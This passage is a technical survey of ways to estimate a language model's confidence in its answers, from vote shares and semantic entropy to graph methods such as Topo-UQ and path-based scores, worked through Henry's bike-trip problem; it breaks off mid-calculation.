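# Estimating a language model's confidence in an answer from the structure of its reasoning steps

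## Confidence in an answer and how it is measured

Confidence estimation assigns an answer a number that tracks how likely the answer is to be correct. This matters for language models, which generate text one word or word-piece (a token) at a time, because their wrong answers usually read as fluently as their right ones. With a usable number, a clinic or law firm could accept high-scoring answers and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. The simplest methods compare final answers or ask the model to rate itself. A model that reasons in writing also produces a *reasoning chain*, a sequence of steps that ends in an answer. Since 2025, several research groups have turned those steps into graphs and computed confidence from how the steps connect.

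*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows three solutions to a school problem by PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. In the problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. When the model took the most probable token at every point, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In two further runs it picked tokens partly at random and got the right answer, 25, both times. One run computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

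Suppose a user samples five chains. Two reach 25 by the single subtraction, one reaches 25 by the mile-45 route, and two reach the wrong answer, 40. A vote counts only the final answers, so 25 wins with a share of 0.6. That share would be the same if all three winning chains had followed one route, and it doesn't reflect that the chains ending in 40 never use the 15-mile figure. A chain with a false step also counts in full. For example, another of the printed solutions correctly concludes that Albany, Georgia is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but Wang and colleagues point out that its population figures are slightly off.

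The 0.6 is a *confidence score*, written $C(x,y)$ because it applies to one question $x$ and one answer $y$. An *uncertainty score* $U(x)$ applies to the question alone and rises as the model's behaviour on that question becomes less stable. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bell curve, where the variance is an uncertainty and the closeness of one value to the centre is a confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that one score does not determine the other. For example, if nineteen out of twenty chains agree, uncertainty is low, but the remaining chain's answer deserves little confidence.

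Researchers often reverse an uncertainty score and use it as a confidence score. Wang and Zhang (2026) do this in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* to compare every method on one scale. However, this gives all answers to a question the same score, and Lin and colleagues found that answer-specific scores were better at predicting whether an individual response was right.

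### Ranking and calibration

A good confidence score has two separate properties. It *ranks* correct answers above wrong ones, and it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Three measures are common in this literature, and all three can be computed from the six invented answers in the table. The raw score comes from some method. The recalibrated score replaces each raw value with the actual accuracy of the answers that received it, and the constant score gives every answer the overall accuracy.

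| Answer | Correct? | Raw score | Recalibrated score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 3 | no | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 4 | yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | no | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | no | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **AUROC** | | 72% | 72% | 50% |
| **ECE** | | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **Brier score** | | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. Three correct and three wrong answers make nine pairs. The raw score is higher for the correct answer in five pairs, tied in three and lower in one, so the AUROC is 6.5 out of 9, or about 72%. Random scores give 50% on average.

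*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The three answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.67, a gap of 0.23. The gaps at 0.6 and 0.3 are 0.1 and 0.3, and the weighted average is 0.20. The *Brier score* skips the grouping and averages the squared difference between each confidence $c_j$ and correctness $z_j$ (1 or 0), so lower is better:

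$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(c_j-z_j)^2$$

For the raw score, the squared differences add up to 1.44, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. More than half of that sum comes from answer 3, the one confident mistake. Some papers report the Brier score as a percentage.

The constant score has a perfect ECE but is useless for choosing between answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this problem in general form. Recalibration reduces the ECE to zero without changing AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Fitting it on the same six answers makes the result look better than it should, so in practice one fits it on separate questions. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, and here it is nearly the same for the raw and constant scores.

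AUROC is therefore the measure to use when judging whether reasoning steps carry extra information. A high ECE may only mean that nobody rescaled the score, and rescaling can require few labelled examples. Wang and Zhang set aside just 50 for this sort of tuning. Some methods are in particular need of rescaling, and Lin and colleagues note that one of their own scores could as easily be 10 as 0.4.

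The choice of benchmark also affects how good a confidence estimate looks. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, left out GSM8K, the set of school problems that Henry comes from, because models with around 7 billion parameters already solve more than 90% of it. A method that always reports high confidence would look well calibrated there. At the other extreme, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, observed that small models get good Brier scores on programming problems because nearly all of their programs are wrong.

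### Methods that look only at answers

An *answer-level method* estimates confidence from final answers or from the model's own rating, without using the structure of the reasoning steps. These methods are the baselines that any graph-based method has to outperform.

*Self-consistency* is the vote share from Henry's problem. With $m$ sampled chains and final answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the score of an answer $a$ is the fraction of chains that end in it:

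$$C_{\text{SC}}(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]$$

Wang and colleagues introduced voting among reasoning chains as a way to pick answers. With 40 chains per question, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They noticed that the share of agreeing chains correlated strongly with accuracy, and suggested using it to estimate the model's uncertainty. They also tried weighting each chain by the probability the model assigned to it, adjusted for length. That gave 74.1%, no better than a plain vote, because the model assigned much the same probability to all its chains, good or bad.

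The share has known defects. With five chains, an answer that appears at all can have only five possible shares, so ties are common. There is also no reason for the share to equal the probability that the answer is right. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*, expect the two to rise together but not to match, and recommend a further calibration step. A more serious problem is that if the model makes the same mistake in every chain, the wrong answer gets a share of 1.0.

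A model can also be asked to judge its own answer. For *p(true)*, Kadavath and colleagues showed a model the question and its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and used the probability of "(A)" as the confidence score. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores clustered near 50% and were badly calibrated. Adding examples mostly fixed the calibration but improved AUROC less. Performance also improved when the model first saw five of its own sampled answers, though the benefit was smaller for mathematical solutions and code than for short answers.

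*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a stronger variant of p(true), in which the prompt lists all the sampled answers and includes as many as 20 examples with their correct labels. Methods called p(true) can therefore differ considerably in strength, and a poor result may be due to a bare prompt. P(true) also needs the model's token probabilities, so it is not a *black-box method* (one that uses only the model's text). A user could instead ask the true-or-false question many times and count the replies, but Lin and colleagues note that this is expensive.

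*Verbalized confidence* is a number that the model writes after its answer when the user asks for one. The method is black-box and takes little compute. Because the number comes after the reasoning, it may reflect the steps, but no one inspects how. Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a learned style of speaking more than what the model knows, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats it as a single noisy observation.

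The reliability of verbalized confidence depends heavily on the model. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidence scores stated by chat models without built-in reasoning were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.48 for the other models. Overconfidence still grew as questions got harder. Verbalized confidence from a small chat model is therefore a weak baseline for evaluating a graph method.

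Numerical answers are easy to compare, but answers in words can differ in phrasing and still mean the same thing, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Most methods match such answers with a *natural language inference (NLI) model*, a small model that judges whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. When they checked 300 of these judgements by hand, the NLI model was right on 92.7% for one question set and 95.5% for another. In one case that Farquhar and colleagues show, the clustering wrongly separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so a harmless difference in precision looked like uncertainty.

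*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over such clusters. If $p_k$ is the probability of cluster $k$,

$$U_{\text{SE}}(x)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

The original version computes $p_k$ from token probabilities. A black-box version uses the share of sampled answers in each cluster, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well. Kuhn and colleagues give an example of three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are Paris, Rome and London, the entropy is 0.94. If the first two are instead "Paris" and "It's Paris", they merge into one cluster with a probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

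The semantic entropy of Henry's five chains, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, is 0.67. It would also be 0.67 if three chains had said 40 and two had said 25. Zhang and colleagues left semantic entropy out of their comparison because it is an uncertainty score and cannot rank one answer above another. Like self-consistency, it also does not detect errors that the model repeats on every run, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

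*Degree* and *eccentricity*, both from Lin and colleagues, already use a graph, and it is easy to mistake them for methods that examine reasoning. Each node is a whole response. Each pair of responses $j$ and $k$ gets a similarity $w_{jk}$ between 0 and 1, usually the NLI model's probability of entailment, averaged over both directions. A response's degree is its total similarity to all the responses, itself included, and dividing by $m$ gives a confidence score. The matching uncertainty score is the average dissimilarity over all pairs:

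$$C_{\text{Deg}}(j)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}w_{jk},\qquad U_{\text{Deg}}(x)=1-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,k}w_{jk}$$

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) explains that answers that agree with many others have large degrees. In Henry's case, let $w$ be 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise. Each chain ending in 25 then has a degree of 3 and a confidence of 0.6, and each chain ending in 40 has a confidence of 0.4, the same scores that self-consistency gives. Degree-based scores differ from the vote shares only when similarity can take values between 0 and 1. Such graded similarity does not always help with reasoning. If the nodes hold full written solutions, two sound routes to 25 may look dissimilar because their wording differs.

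Eccentricity turns the same similarities into positions in space. Let $W$ be the table of all similarities and $D$ a table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method forms the matrix

$$L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$$

One method builds a graph of the similarities between responses and takes the eigenvectors of its normalized graph Laplacian that have the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors give each response coordinates that place similar responses close together. A response's confidence is minus its distance from the average position, so outliers score low.

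Li and colleagues train a neural network on a similarity graph of 30 responses per question. The nodes in all of these graphs are responses, not individual reasoning steps.

### Three kinds of edge between steps

In a *reasoning graph*, each node is a reasoning step. A *directed edge* is a one-way link from one node to another, and a *path* is a series of directed edges, each starting where the previous one ended. A *directed acyclic graph* (DAG) is a graph of directed edges in which no path returns to its starting node. The *adjacency matrix* stores the graph as a table, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge runs from node $i$ to node $j$, and a 0 otherwise.

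What an edge means is up to whoever builds the graph. Consider one solution to Henry's problem in three steps:

1. The first stop was at mile 20.
2. The second stop was at mile 60 − 15 = 45.
3. The stops were 45 − 20 = 25 miles apart.

An *order edge* records only that one step came after another in the text, so the order edges here run from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. A *dependency edge* records that a step uses another step's conclusion as a premise. Step 3 uses both of the earlier steps, while step 2 makes no use of step 1, so the dependency edges run from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3. The two adjacency matrices differ:

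$$A_{\text{order}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad A_{\text{dependency}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If step 1 were wrong, the dependency edges would give reason to doubt step 3 but not step 2, while the order edges would give reason to doubt both. Swapping the first two steps would change the order edges but leave the argument and its dependency edges the same.

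An *equivalence edge* joins steps from different chains that have the same meaning. If a second chain opens with "Henry stopped for the second time 45 miles in", an equivalence edge links that sentence to step 2 above. Finding these pairs requires an NLI model or another language model as a judge, and each misjudged pair adds a false edge or omits a true one. Equivalence holds in both directions, so these edges create loops, and the graph is no longer a DAG unless the builder merges equivalent steps into one node. Merging can still leave a loop if two chains contain the same steps in opposite orders.

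Papers often call a graph "logical" when it has no dependency edges. Zhang and colleagues describe the links inside a chain as "forward logical progression", but their procedure joins each step to the one written just before it, regardless of content. It then links equivalent steps across chains, so the graph has only order edges and equivalence edges. According to Wang and Zhang, *Topo-UQ*, a 2025 method that compares whole reasoning graphs, does use dependency edges. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) also uses a graph because its simpler way of scoring steps "ignores structural dependencies among reasoning steps".

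All of these proposals rest on the hypothesis that knowing how the steps connect can improve an estimate of whether an answer is correct, even when the final answers of all the sampled chains are already known. Self-consistency is a natural baseline because it amounts to counting the edges that arrive at an answer node and ignoring the rest of the graph. A fair test gives self-consistency and the graph method the same sampled chains and compares how well they rank the answers.

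Zhang and colleagues support the hypothesis by arguing that reasoning steps build on one another, unlike separate facts in a biography, so checking only the end discards evidence. Henry's problem lends this some support, because two different calculations that both give 25 seem less likely to share an error than two copies of one calculation. But all the chains come from a single model, so if it misinterprets the question, the same error can appear in every chain.

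It is unclear whether varied reasoning should raise or lower confidence in an answer. Zhang and colleagues expect an answer to be right more often when many diverse paths lead to it. In Topo-UQ, more varied reasoning graphs mean higher uncertainty. Wang and Zhang add that chains can start from different assumptions and all be valid, in which case variety among the steps does not indicate an error.

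## Comparing whole reasoning graphs by edit distance

Topo-UQ asks a model to explain its answer to the same question several times, each time as a graph, and turns the differences between the graphs into an uncertainty score. *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (Da, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method in February, and a revised version of the paper appeared in October at COLM, a conference on language models.

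### How the model builds the graph

The paper's running example is the question "If it is currently summer in Australia, what season is it in Canada?" Three kinds of prompt produce the graph. The first has the model list the sub-questions it needs to settle, such as where each country lies and how the Earth's tilt affects the seasons. The second has it answer each one briefly. The third gives worked examples and has the model link the sub-questions and answers into a path from the question to the result.

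The answers become nodes, and the sub-questions become labels on the edges. In the example, one edge runs from the question to "Australia is in the Southern Hemisphere" and another to "Canada is located in the Northern Hemisphere". Both nodes lead to the statement that the countries are in opposite hemispheres, then to opposite seasons, and finally to the answer, winter. These are dependency edges, since the third statement follows from the first two together.

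However, the model declares these dependencies itself, and the procedure doesn't check them. The model also produces the graph in response to special prompts, so the graph may differ from the steps it would write when simply solving the problem. Some models struggle with the format. Da and colleagues found that Phi-4 and Llama-3-8B, the two smallest open models they tested, were the least reliable at producing a valid path from question to result.

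The graph also gives a *redundancy rate*, the share of nodes that lie on no path from the question to the result. The season graph has six nodes, including the question and the result. If the model added a seventh that did not lead to the result, the rate would be 1/7, or 14%. GPT-4o-mini had a notably high rate. The rate describes efficiency and is not used in the uncertainty score.

### Edit distance step by step

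*Graph edit distance* is the lowest total cost of the changes that turn one graph into another. The changes are substituting, deleting and inserting nodes or edges. To make the costs reflect meaning, Topo-UQ first uses BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to convert the text of each node and edge into an *embedding*, a list of numbers $h$ that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Substituting one node for another costs

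$$c_{\text{sub}}(v_i,v_j)=1-\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

A node without a partner in the other graph has to go. In the February version, deleting it costs one minus its average similarity to the other nodes in its own graph, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes:

$$c_{\text{del}}(v_i)=1-\frac{1}{|V|-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\cos(h_i,h_k)$$

A node that mostly repeats the others is therefore cheap to delete, and a distinctive one is expensive.

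The *Hungarian algorithm*, a standard procedure for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost without trying every combination. Suppose graph A holds the three-step solution to Henry's problem and graph B holds a wrong solution that skips the second stop. The table gives invented substitution costs.

| | B1: first stop at mile 20 | B2: stops 40 miles apart |
|---|---|---|
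| A1: first stop at mile 20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A2: second stop at mile 45 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A3: stops 25 miles apart | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The pairing with the lowest total is A1 with B1 and A3 with B2, at 0.1, which leaves A2 unpaired. If A2's similarity is 0.8 to A1 and 0.6 to A3, the average is 0.7 and deleting A2 adds 0.3, so the distance between the two sets of nodes is 0.4. The method does the same for the sub-questions on the edges and sums the two distances.

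Most of this distance comes from the missing step. The wrong result adds only 0.1, assuming that two sentences differing in one number have similar embeddings. If BERT does embed such sentences similarly, Topo-UQ will be more sensitive to missing or reworded steps than to wrong numbers, which is a drawback in arithmetic.

The COLM version changed the deletion cost to the average of two terms. One is the old cost, and the other is the node's similarity to its closest counterpart in the other graph:

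$$c_{\text{del}}(v_i)=\frac12\Bigl[\max_{j}\cos(h_i,h_j)+1-\frac{1}{|V|-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\cos(h_i,h_k)\Bigr]$$

Here $j$ runs over the nodes of the other graph. Deleting A2 now costs (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55, and the distance rises to 0.65. Da and colleagues reason that deleting a node with a close counterpart loses useful information about how the graphs align. But the new term also gives a node that resembles nothing in the other graph a lower deletion cost than a near-copy, even though the unmatched node is the larger difference between the graphs.

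A more basic problem is that both versions compare edges only by the text of their sub-questions and ignore which nodes the edges connect. Suppose two graphs contain the same steps and sub-questions, but the last step depends on step 1 in one graph and on step 2 in the other. The distance between them is zero. Adding an edge increases the distance, but moving one doesn't. The score therefore depends on what the steps say and how many there are, and hardly at all on how they connect.

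The printed total counts leftover nodes only in the first graph, so in the February version the distance from A to B is 0.4 but the distance from B to A is 0.1. This may be a slip, because the COLM paper gives insertions the same formula as deletions. The total is also a plain sum, so longer solutions tend to be further apart.

### Variance as the uncertainty score

With $L$ explanations of one question, the pairwise distances fill an $L\times L$ table $D$. The uncertainty score is their variance:

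$$U_{\text{Topo}}(x)=\text{Var}(D)$$

Da and colleagues interpret a higher variance as greater inconsistency in the model's reasoning. But variance measures how unequal the distances between pairs of graphs are, not how large they are. It is zero when all the graphs are identical, and also when every graph differs from every other by the same amount.

The next table gives the variance for ten graphs, with a distance of 0 between identical graphs and 1 between different ones. The paper does not specify whether the variance includes the diagonal of $D$, which holds each graph's zero distance from itself, so the table shows the variance with and without it.

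| Ten graphs | Mean distance over pairs | Variance over pairs | Variance with the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine identical, one different | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Two groups of five | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All different | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

Either way, a model that gives ten different arguments gets a lower uncertainty score than one that gives the same argument nine times out of ten. A score of zero is unlikely because real distances are rarely all equal, but large and similar distances still produce a misleadingly low score. The mean distance avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues' degree-based uncertainty is a mean distance between whole responses.

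Even the mean edit distance would not distinguish harmless variety from confusion. Da and colleagues show three different graphs for the season question, all of which reach the answer "winter". One goes through hemispheres and the Earth's tilt, another goes through the months in which each season falls, and the third starts from why seasons exist.

### Step agreement without a graph

The main baseline for Topo-UQ is *chain-of-thought agreement* (CoTA), from Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*. It compares two reasoning chains step by step. For each step in either chain, an NLI model checks whether the other chain contains a step that means the same, and CoTA is the share of steps with such a match. With $N_a$ and $N_b$ steps in the two chains, and $E=1$ for a match and 0 otherwise,

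$$\text{CoTA}(a,b)=\frac{1}{N_a+N_b}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{N_a}\max_j E(s_{ai},s_{bj})+\sum_{j=1}^{N_b}\max_i E(s_{ai},s_{bj})\Bigr)$$

In Henry's problem, the correct three-step chain and the wrong two-step chain share only one step, the first stop at mile 20. That step matches in both chains, so two of the five steps match and the agreement is 2/5, or 0.4. CoTA ignores the order of the steps and the dependencies between them, so shuffling the steps doesn't change the agreement. The final score is the average agreement between an original chain and several others, generated by paraphrasing the question or by repeated sampling.

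Tanneru and colleagues compared this score between correct and wrong answers, using 100 questions from each of five datasets. They reported that correct answers had more consistent explanations on average, but few of the differences were statistically significant. None of the ten comparisons with GPT-3.5 reached the usual 5% threshold. Four of the ten with InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, did, all on mathematics problems.

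Da and colleagues added three simpler baselines, Embed-UQ, Entail-UQ and NLI-logit, which compare whole explanations instead of steps and then take the variance. Embed-UQ compares the explanations' embeddings, while the other two use an NLI model's output. None of the baselines uses the mean graph distance, so the experiments can't show whether variance was a good choice.

### Faithfulness as the target

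Da and colleagues did not test whether Topo-UQ predicts correct answers. They tested whether it tracks *faithfulness*, meaning how far an answer really depends on the written reasoning, which other research has shown is not guaranteed. Their measure is *early answering*, which Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher cuts an explanation off after its first step, then after its second, and so on, and each time asks the model for an answer. If the model gives its final answer $a$ from only part of the reasoning, the remaining steps were probably unnecessary. For $n$ steps,

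$$V_{\text{faith}}=1-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x,s_1,\dots,s_k)=a\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the model's answer after $k$ steps. Suppose that the model answers 40 after the first step of Henry's solution, and 25 after two steps and after all three. Two out of three answers match the final one, so faithfulness is 1/3. The last answer matches by definition, which caps the score at 2/3 for three steps and 0.9 for ten.

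A score that tracks faithfulness well could still be useless, or even misleading, as a guide to correctness. A model that can easily solve Henry's problem may answer 25 after the first step, which makes its reasoning look unfaithful although the answer is right. On a hard problem, a model may depend on every step and still be wrong.

The experiment covered five models and three datasets: GSM8K, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and GeoQA, a set of conditional geography questions that the group wrote. For each dataset, the group drew 1,000 subsets of 20 questions, with ten responses to each question, and correlated uncertainty with faithfulness in these subsets. They expected faithful explanations to have low uncertainty, so a correlation closer to −1 is better. The table gives the Pearson correlations from the COLM version, with the best baseline next to each Topo-UQ result.

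| Model | GSM8K: Topo-UQ | GSM8K: best baseline | BoolQ: Topo-UQ | BoolQ: best baseline | GeoQA: Topo-UQ | GeoQA: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.35 | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into Llama-3-70B) | −0.22 | −0.40 | −0.29 | −0.22 | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.43 | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.08 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
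| Phi-4 | +0.12 | −0.14 | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Topo-UQ is ahead in nine of the fifteen cases, although the paper says its results "consistently outperform the baseline methods". CoTA does better on GSM8K for DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, as does Entail-UQ on BoolQ for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4. Da and colleagues suggest that the method suits models that follow instructions well, since Phi-4 and Llama-3-8B often failed to produce valid graphs. That explanation fits the results for Phi-4, where Topo-UQ loses to a baseline on all three datasets, but not those for Llama-3-8B, where it beats every baseline on all three.

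CoTA measures agreement, so its scores have to be reversed to measure uncertainty, but the description of the baseline doesn't mention reversing them. If they weren't reversed, CoTA's −0.40 for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K should be +0.40, and Topo-UQ would have the better result there.

The correlations are modest even where Topo-UQ outperforms the other methods. The strongest, −0.43, accounts for about 18% of the variation in faithfulness. With a single sample of 20 questions, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.44 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. Repeated sampling makes the estimate more stable only if the samples cover many different questions, and the paper reports no error ranges.

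The strongest correlations in the experiment are positive, not negative. For DeepSeek-R1, Entail-UQ rises with faithfulness on every dataset, with correlations of +0.68 on GSM8K, +0.48 on BoolQ and +0.65 on GeoQA. One possible reason is that harder questions make a model's explanations more varied and also make it depend more on its steps. If so, there is no good reason to expect uncertainty to fall as faithfulness rises, and a negative correlation is doubtful evidence that an uncertainty measure is good.

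Of the ten GSM8K and BoolQ results for Topo-UQ, only Llama-3.3-70B on BoolQ changed in the COLM version, from −0.14 to −0.24. It would be surprising if a new deletion cost had left the other nine the same to two decimal places, so it is unclear which formula produced the published numbers.

Da and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the method only against faithfulness and that a link to correctness would be useful in practice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared Topo-UQ with their own method in *GUT*. With the small model Qwen3-4B, Topo-UQ's AUROC for correctness was 65% on GSM8K but only 53% on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems.

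## Scoring answers by the routes that lead to them

Topo-UQ produces one number per question, so it can't help a user choose between 25 and 40 as the answer to Henry's problem. In November 2025, at the language-processing conference EMNLP, Zhang and colleagues presented a method that gives each answer its own confidence score. It puts all the sampled chains into a single graph, with the question at one end and the different final answers at the other. Their idea is that an answer deserves more trust when many different routes lead to it.

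### Building one graph from ten chains

The model writes ten chains per question, with enough randomness that they can take different routes. The prompt contains three worked examples and asks for numbered steps, each as small as possible. The chains averaged about five or six steps.

Order edges then run from the question to the first step of every chain, from each step to the next, and from the last step to the answer. Chains with the same answer share one answer node. The prompt requires each step to follow logically from the one before, but nobody checks whether it does, so the edges within a chain are not dependency edges.

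A second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, identifies the equivalence edges. It takes one step and a whole other chain as input, and outputs the number of the matching step or "none". A matching step must contain the same reasoning and nothing additional or conflicting. Finding the matches takes hundreds of checks per question. Two of the three scores keep matching steps as separate nodes joined by two-way edges. The third merges them into one node, weighted by the number of original steps it contains.

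Zhang and colleagues warn that false matches can create shortcuts and loops. They found loops in under 5% of graphs and removed them by deleting equivalence edges. They must mean loops of more than two nodes, since any two-way edge already forms a loop of two. They did not measure how often the judge was right.

There is some evidence that a judge of this size is too weak. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merged steps from 12 chains by four models, though it used dependency edges and aimed to pick the best answer, not estimate confidence. When a 27-billion-parameter model extracted and matched the steps, the graph gave the right answer 69.9% of the time, against 68.9% for a plain vote. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to 68.3%. Merging by embeddings alone gave 67.5%, because steps with similar wording but different numbers ended up in the same node.

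### Three formulas and one example

*CenConf* uses Katz centrality, which gives every node a base value $\beta$ plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the centrality of each node that points to it. With $A_{jv}=1$ if an edge runs from $j$ to $v$, and 0 otherwise,

$$K(v)=\beta+\alpha\sum_j A_{jv}K(j),\qquad C_{\text{Cen}}(a)=\frac{K(a)}{\sum_{a'}K(a')}$$

where $a'$ runs over all the answers. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so influence shrinks tenfold with every edge.

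*PathConv* counts the paths $P(a)$ from the question to an answer:

$$C_{\text{Conv}}(a)=\frac{|P(a)|}{\sum_{a'}|P(a')|}$$

For the count to be finite, a path must not visit the same node twice.

*PathWeight* uses the merged graph. It multiplies the node weights $w(v)$ along each path $\pi$ and adds up the products:

$$C_{\text{Weight}}(a)=\frac{\sum_{\pi\in P(a)}\prod_{v\in\pi}w(v)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_{\pi\in P(a')}\prod_{v\in\pi}w(v)}$$

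Suppose a model writes four chains of two steps each. Chains 1 and 2 contain the same two steps and end in 12. Chains 3 and 4 end in 15 and share no steps with each other or with the first two. The vote is a tie, so self-consistency gives 12 a confidence of 0.50.

With a base of 1 in CenConf, the question has a centrality of 1, the first steps of chains 3 and 4 have 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and their second steps have 1.11. The answer 15 gets 1 + 0.1 × 2.22 = 1.222. In chains 1 and 2, the matching first steps also add to each other's centrality, so each has $K=1+0.1(1+K)$, which gives 1.222. Their second steps also add to each other and have 1.247, so the answer 12 gets 1 + 0.1 × 2.494 = 1.249. Its confidence is 1.249/(1.249 + 1.222), or about 0.51.

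In PathWeight, the single path to 12 passes through two merged nodes, each of weight 2, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. Each of the two paths to 15 scores 1. The confidence in 12 is therefore 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 0.67.

PathConv gives the answer 12 an even higher confidence, 8/10. A path to 12 can start in either chain, and at each of the two steps it can either continue directly or first cross to the matching step in the other chain. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths to 12, compared with two to 15.

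In this example, the routes to 15 are the diverse ones, but every score favours 12. PathConv's eight paths to 12 recombine the same two steps. So in practice these formulas measure repetition between chains, which is nearly the opposite of the diversity that Zhang and colleagues cite as their reason for using them.

Because PathWeight multiplies, its preference for repeated steps grows quickly with the length of the chains. Suppose that six chains out of ten reach one answer and four reach another, with five steps that are identical within each group. The confidence in the majority answer is

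$$\frac{6^5}{6^5+4^5}=\frac{7776}{8800}\approx 0.88$$

If the chains had no steps in common, the confidence would be 0.60, the same as the vote. So with full sharing, PathWeight is a vote in which each count is raised to the fifth power. The result also depends on how finely the model divides its reasoning into steps. If chains 1 and 2 split both of their steps in half, the score for the answer 12 rises from 4 to 16 and its confidence from 0.67 to 0.89, with no new evidence. Steps that every chain contains, such as a restatement of the question, don't affect the confidence because they multiply both answers' scores by the same factor.

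CenConf stays much closer to the vote. In the 6 to 4 case, it gives the majority answer 0.54 if the chains share nothing and 0.60 if they share everything within their group. However, each additional answer adds its own base value to the denominator, so CenConf falls as the number of different answers rises. Votes of 8 to 2 and 8 to 1 to 1 both give the leading answer a share of 0.8, but without shared steps CenConf gives it 0.61 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

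### Estimating the path count by random walk

Counting every path soon becomes impractical. If all ten chains contain an equivalent step, a path can enter at any of the ten copies and visit any of the others in any order, so there are almost ten million ways through that step. For large graphs, Zhang and colleagues describe a sampling method. Each walk starts at the question and follows outgoing edges chosen uniformly at random. Its weight starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 at every move. The estimate for an answer is the average weight of the walks when they reach it. Walks that don't reach it within a set number of rounds, normally $L=12$, count as zero.

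The printed algorithm estimates a discounted chance of arrival, not the number of paths. The probability that a walk follows a particular path shrinks at every fork, so paths through well-connected steps come up less often. Correcting for this would require multiplying each arrival by the number of choices the walk had at every fork and stopping the walk from revisiting nodes, but the algorithm does neither.

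In the four-chain example, half of the walks start towards each answer. Those that start towards 15 always arrive in three moves. Those that start towards 12 have an even chance, at every step, of crossing to the other copy, which uses up a move and costs another factor of $\gamma$. Ignoring the limit on rounds, the confidence in 12 is

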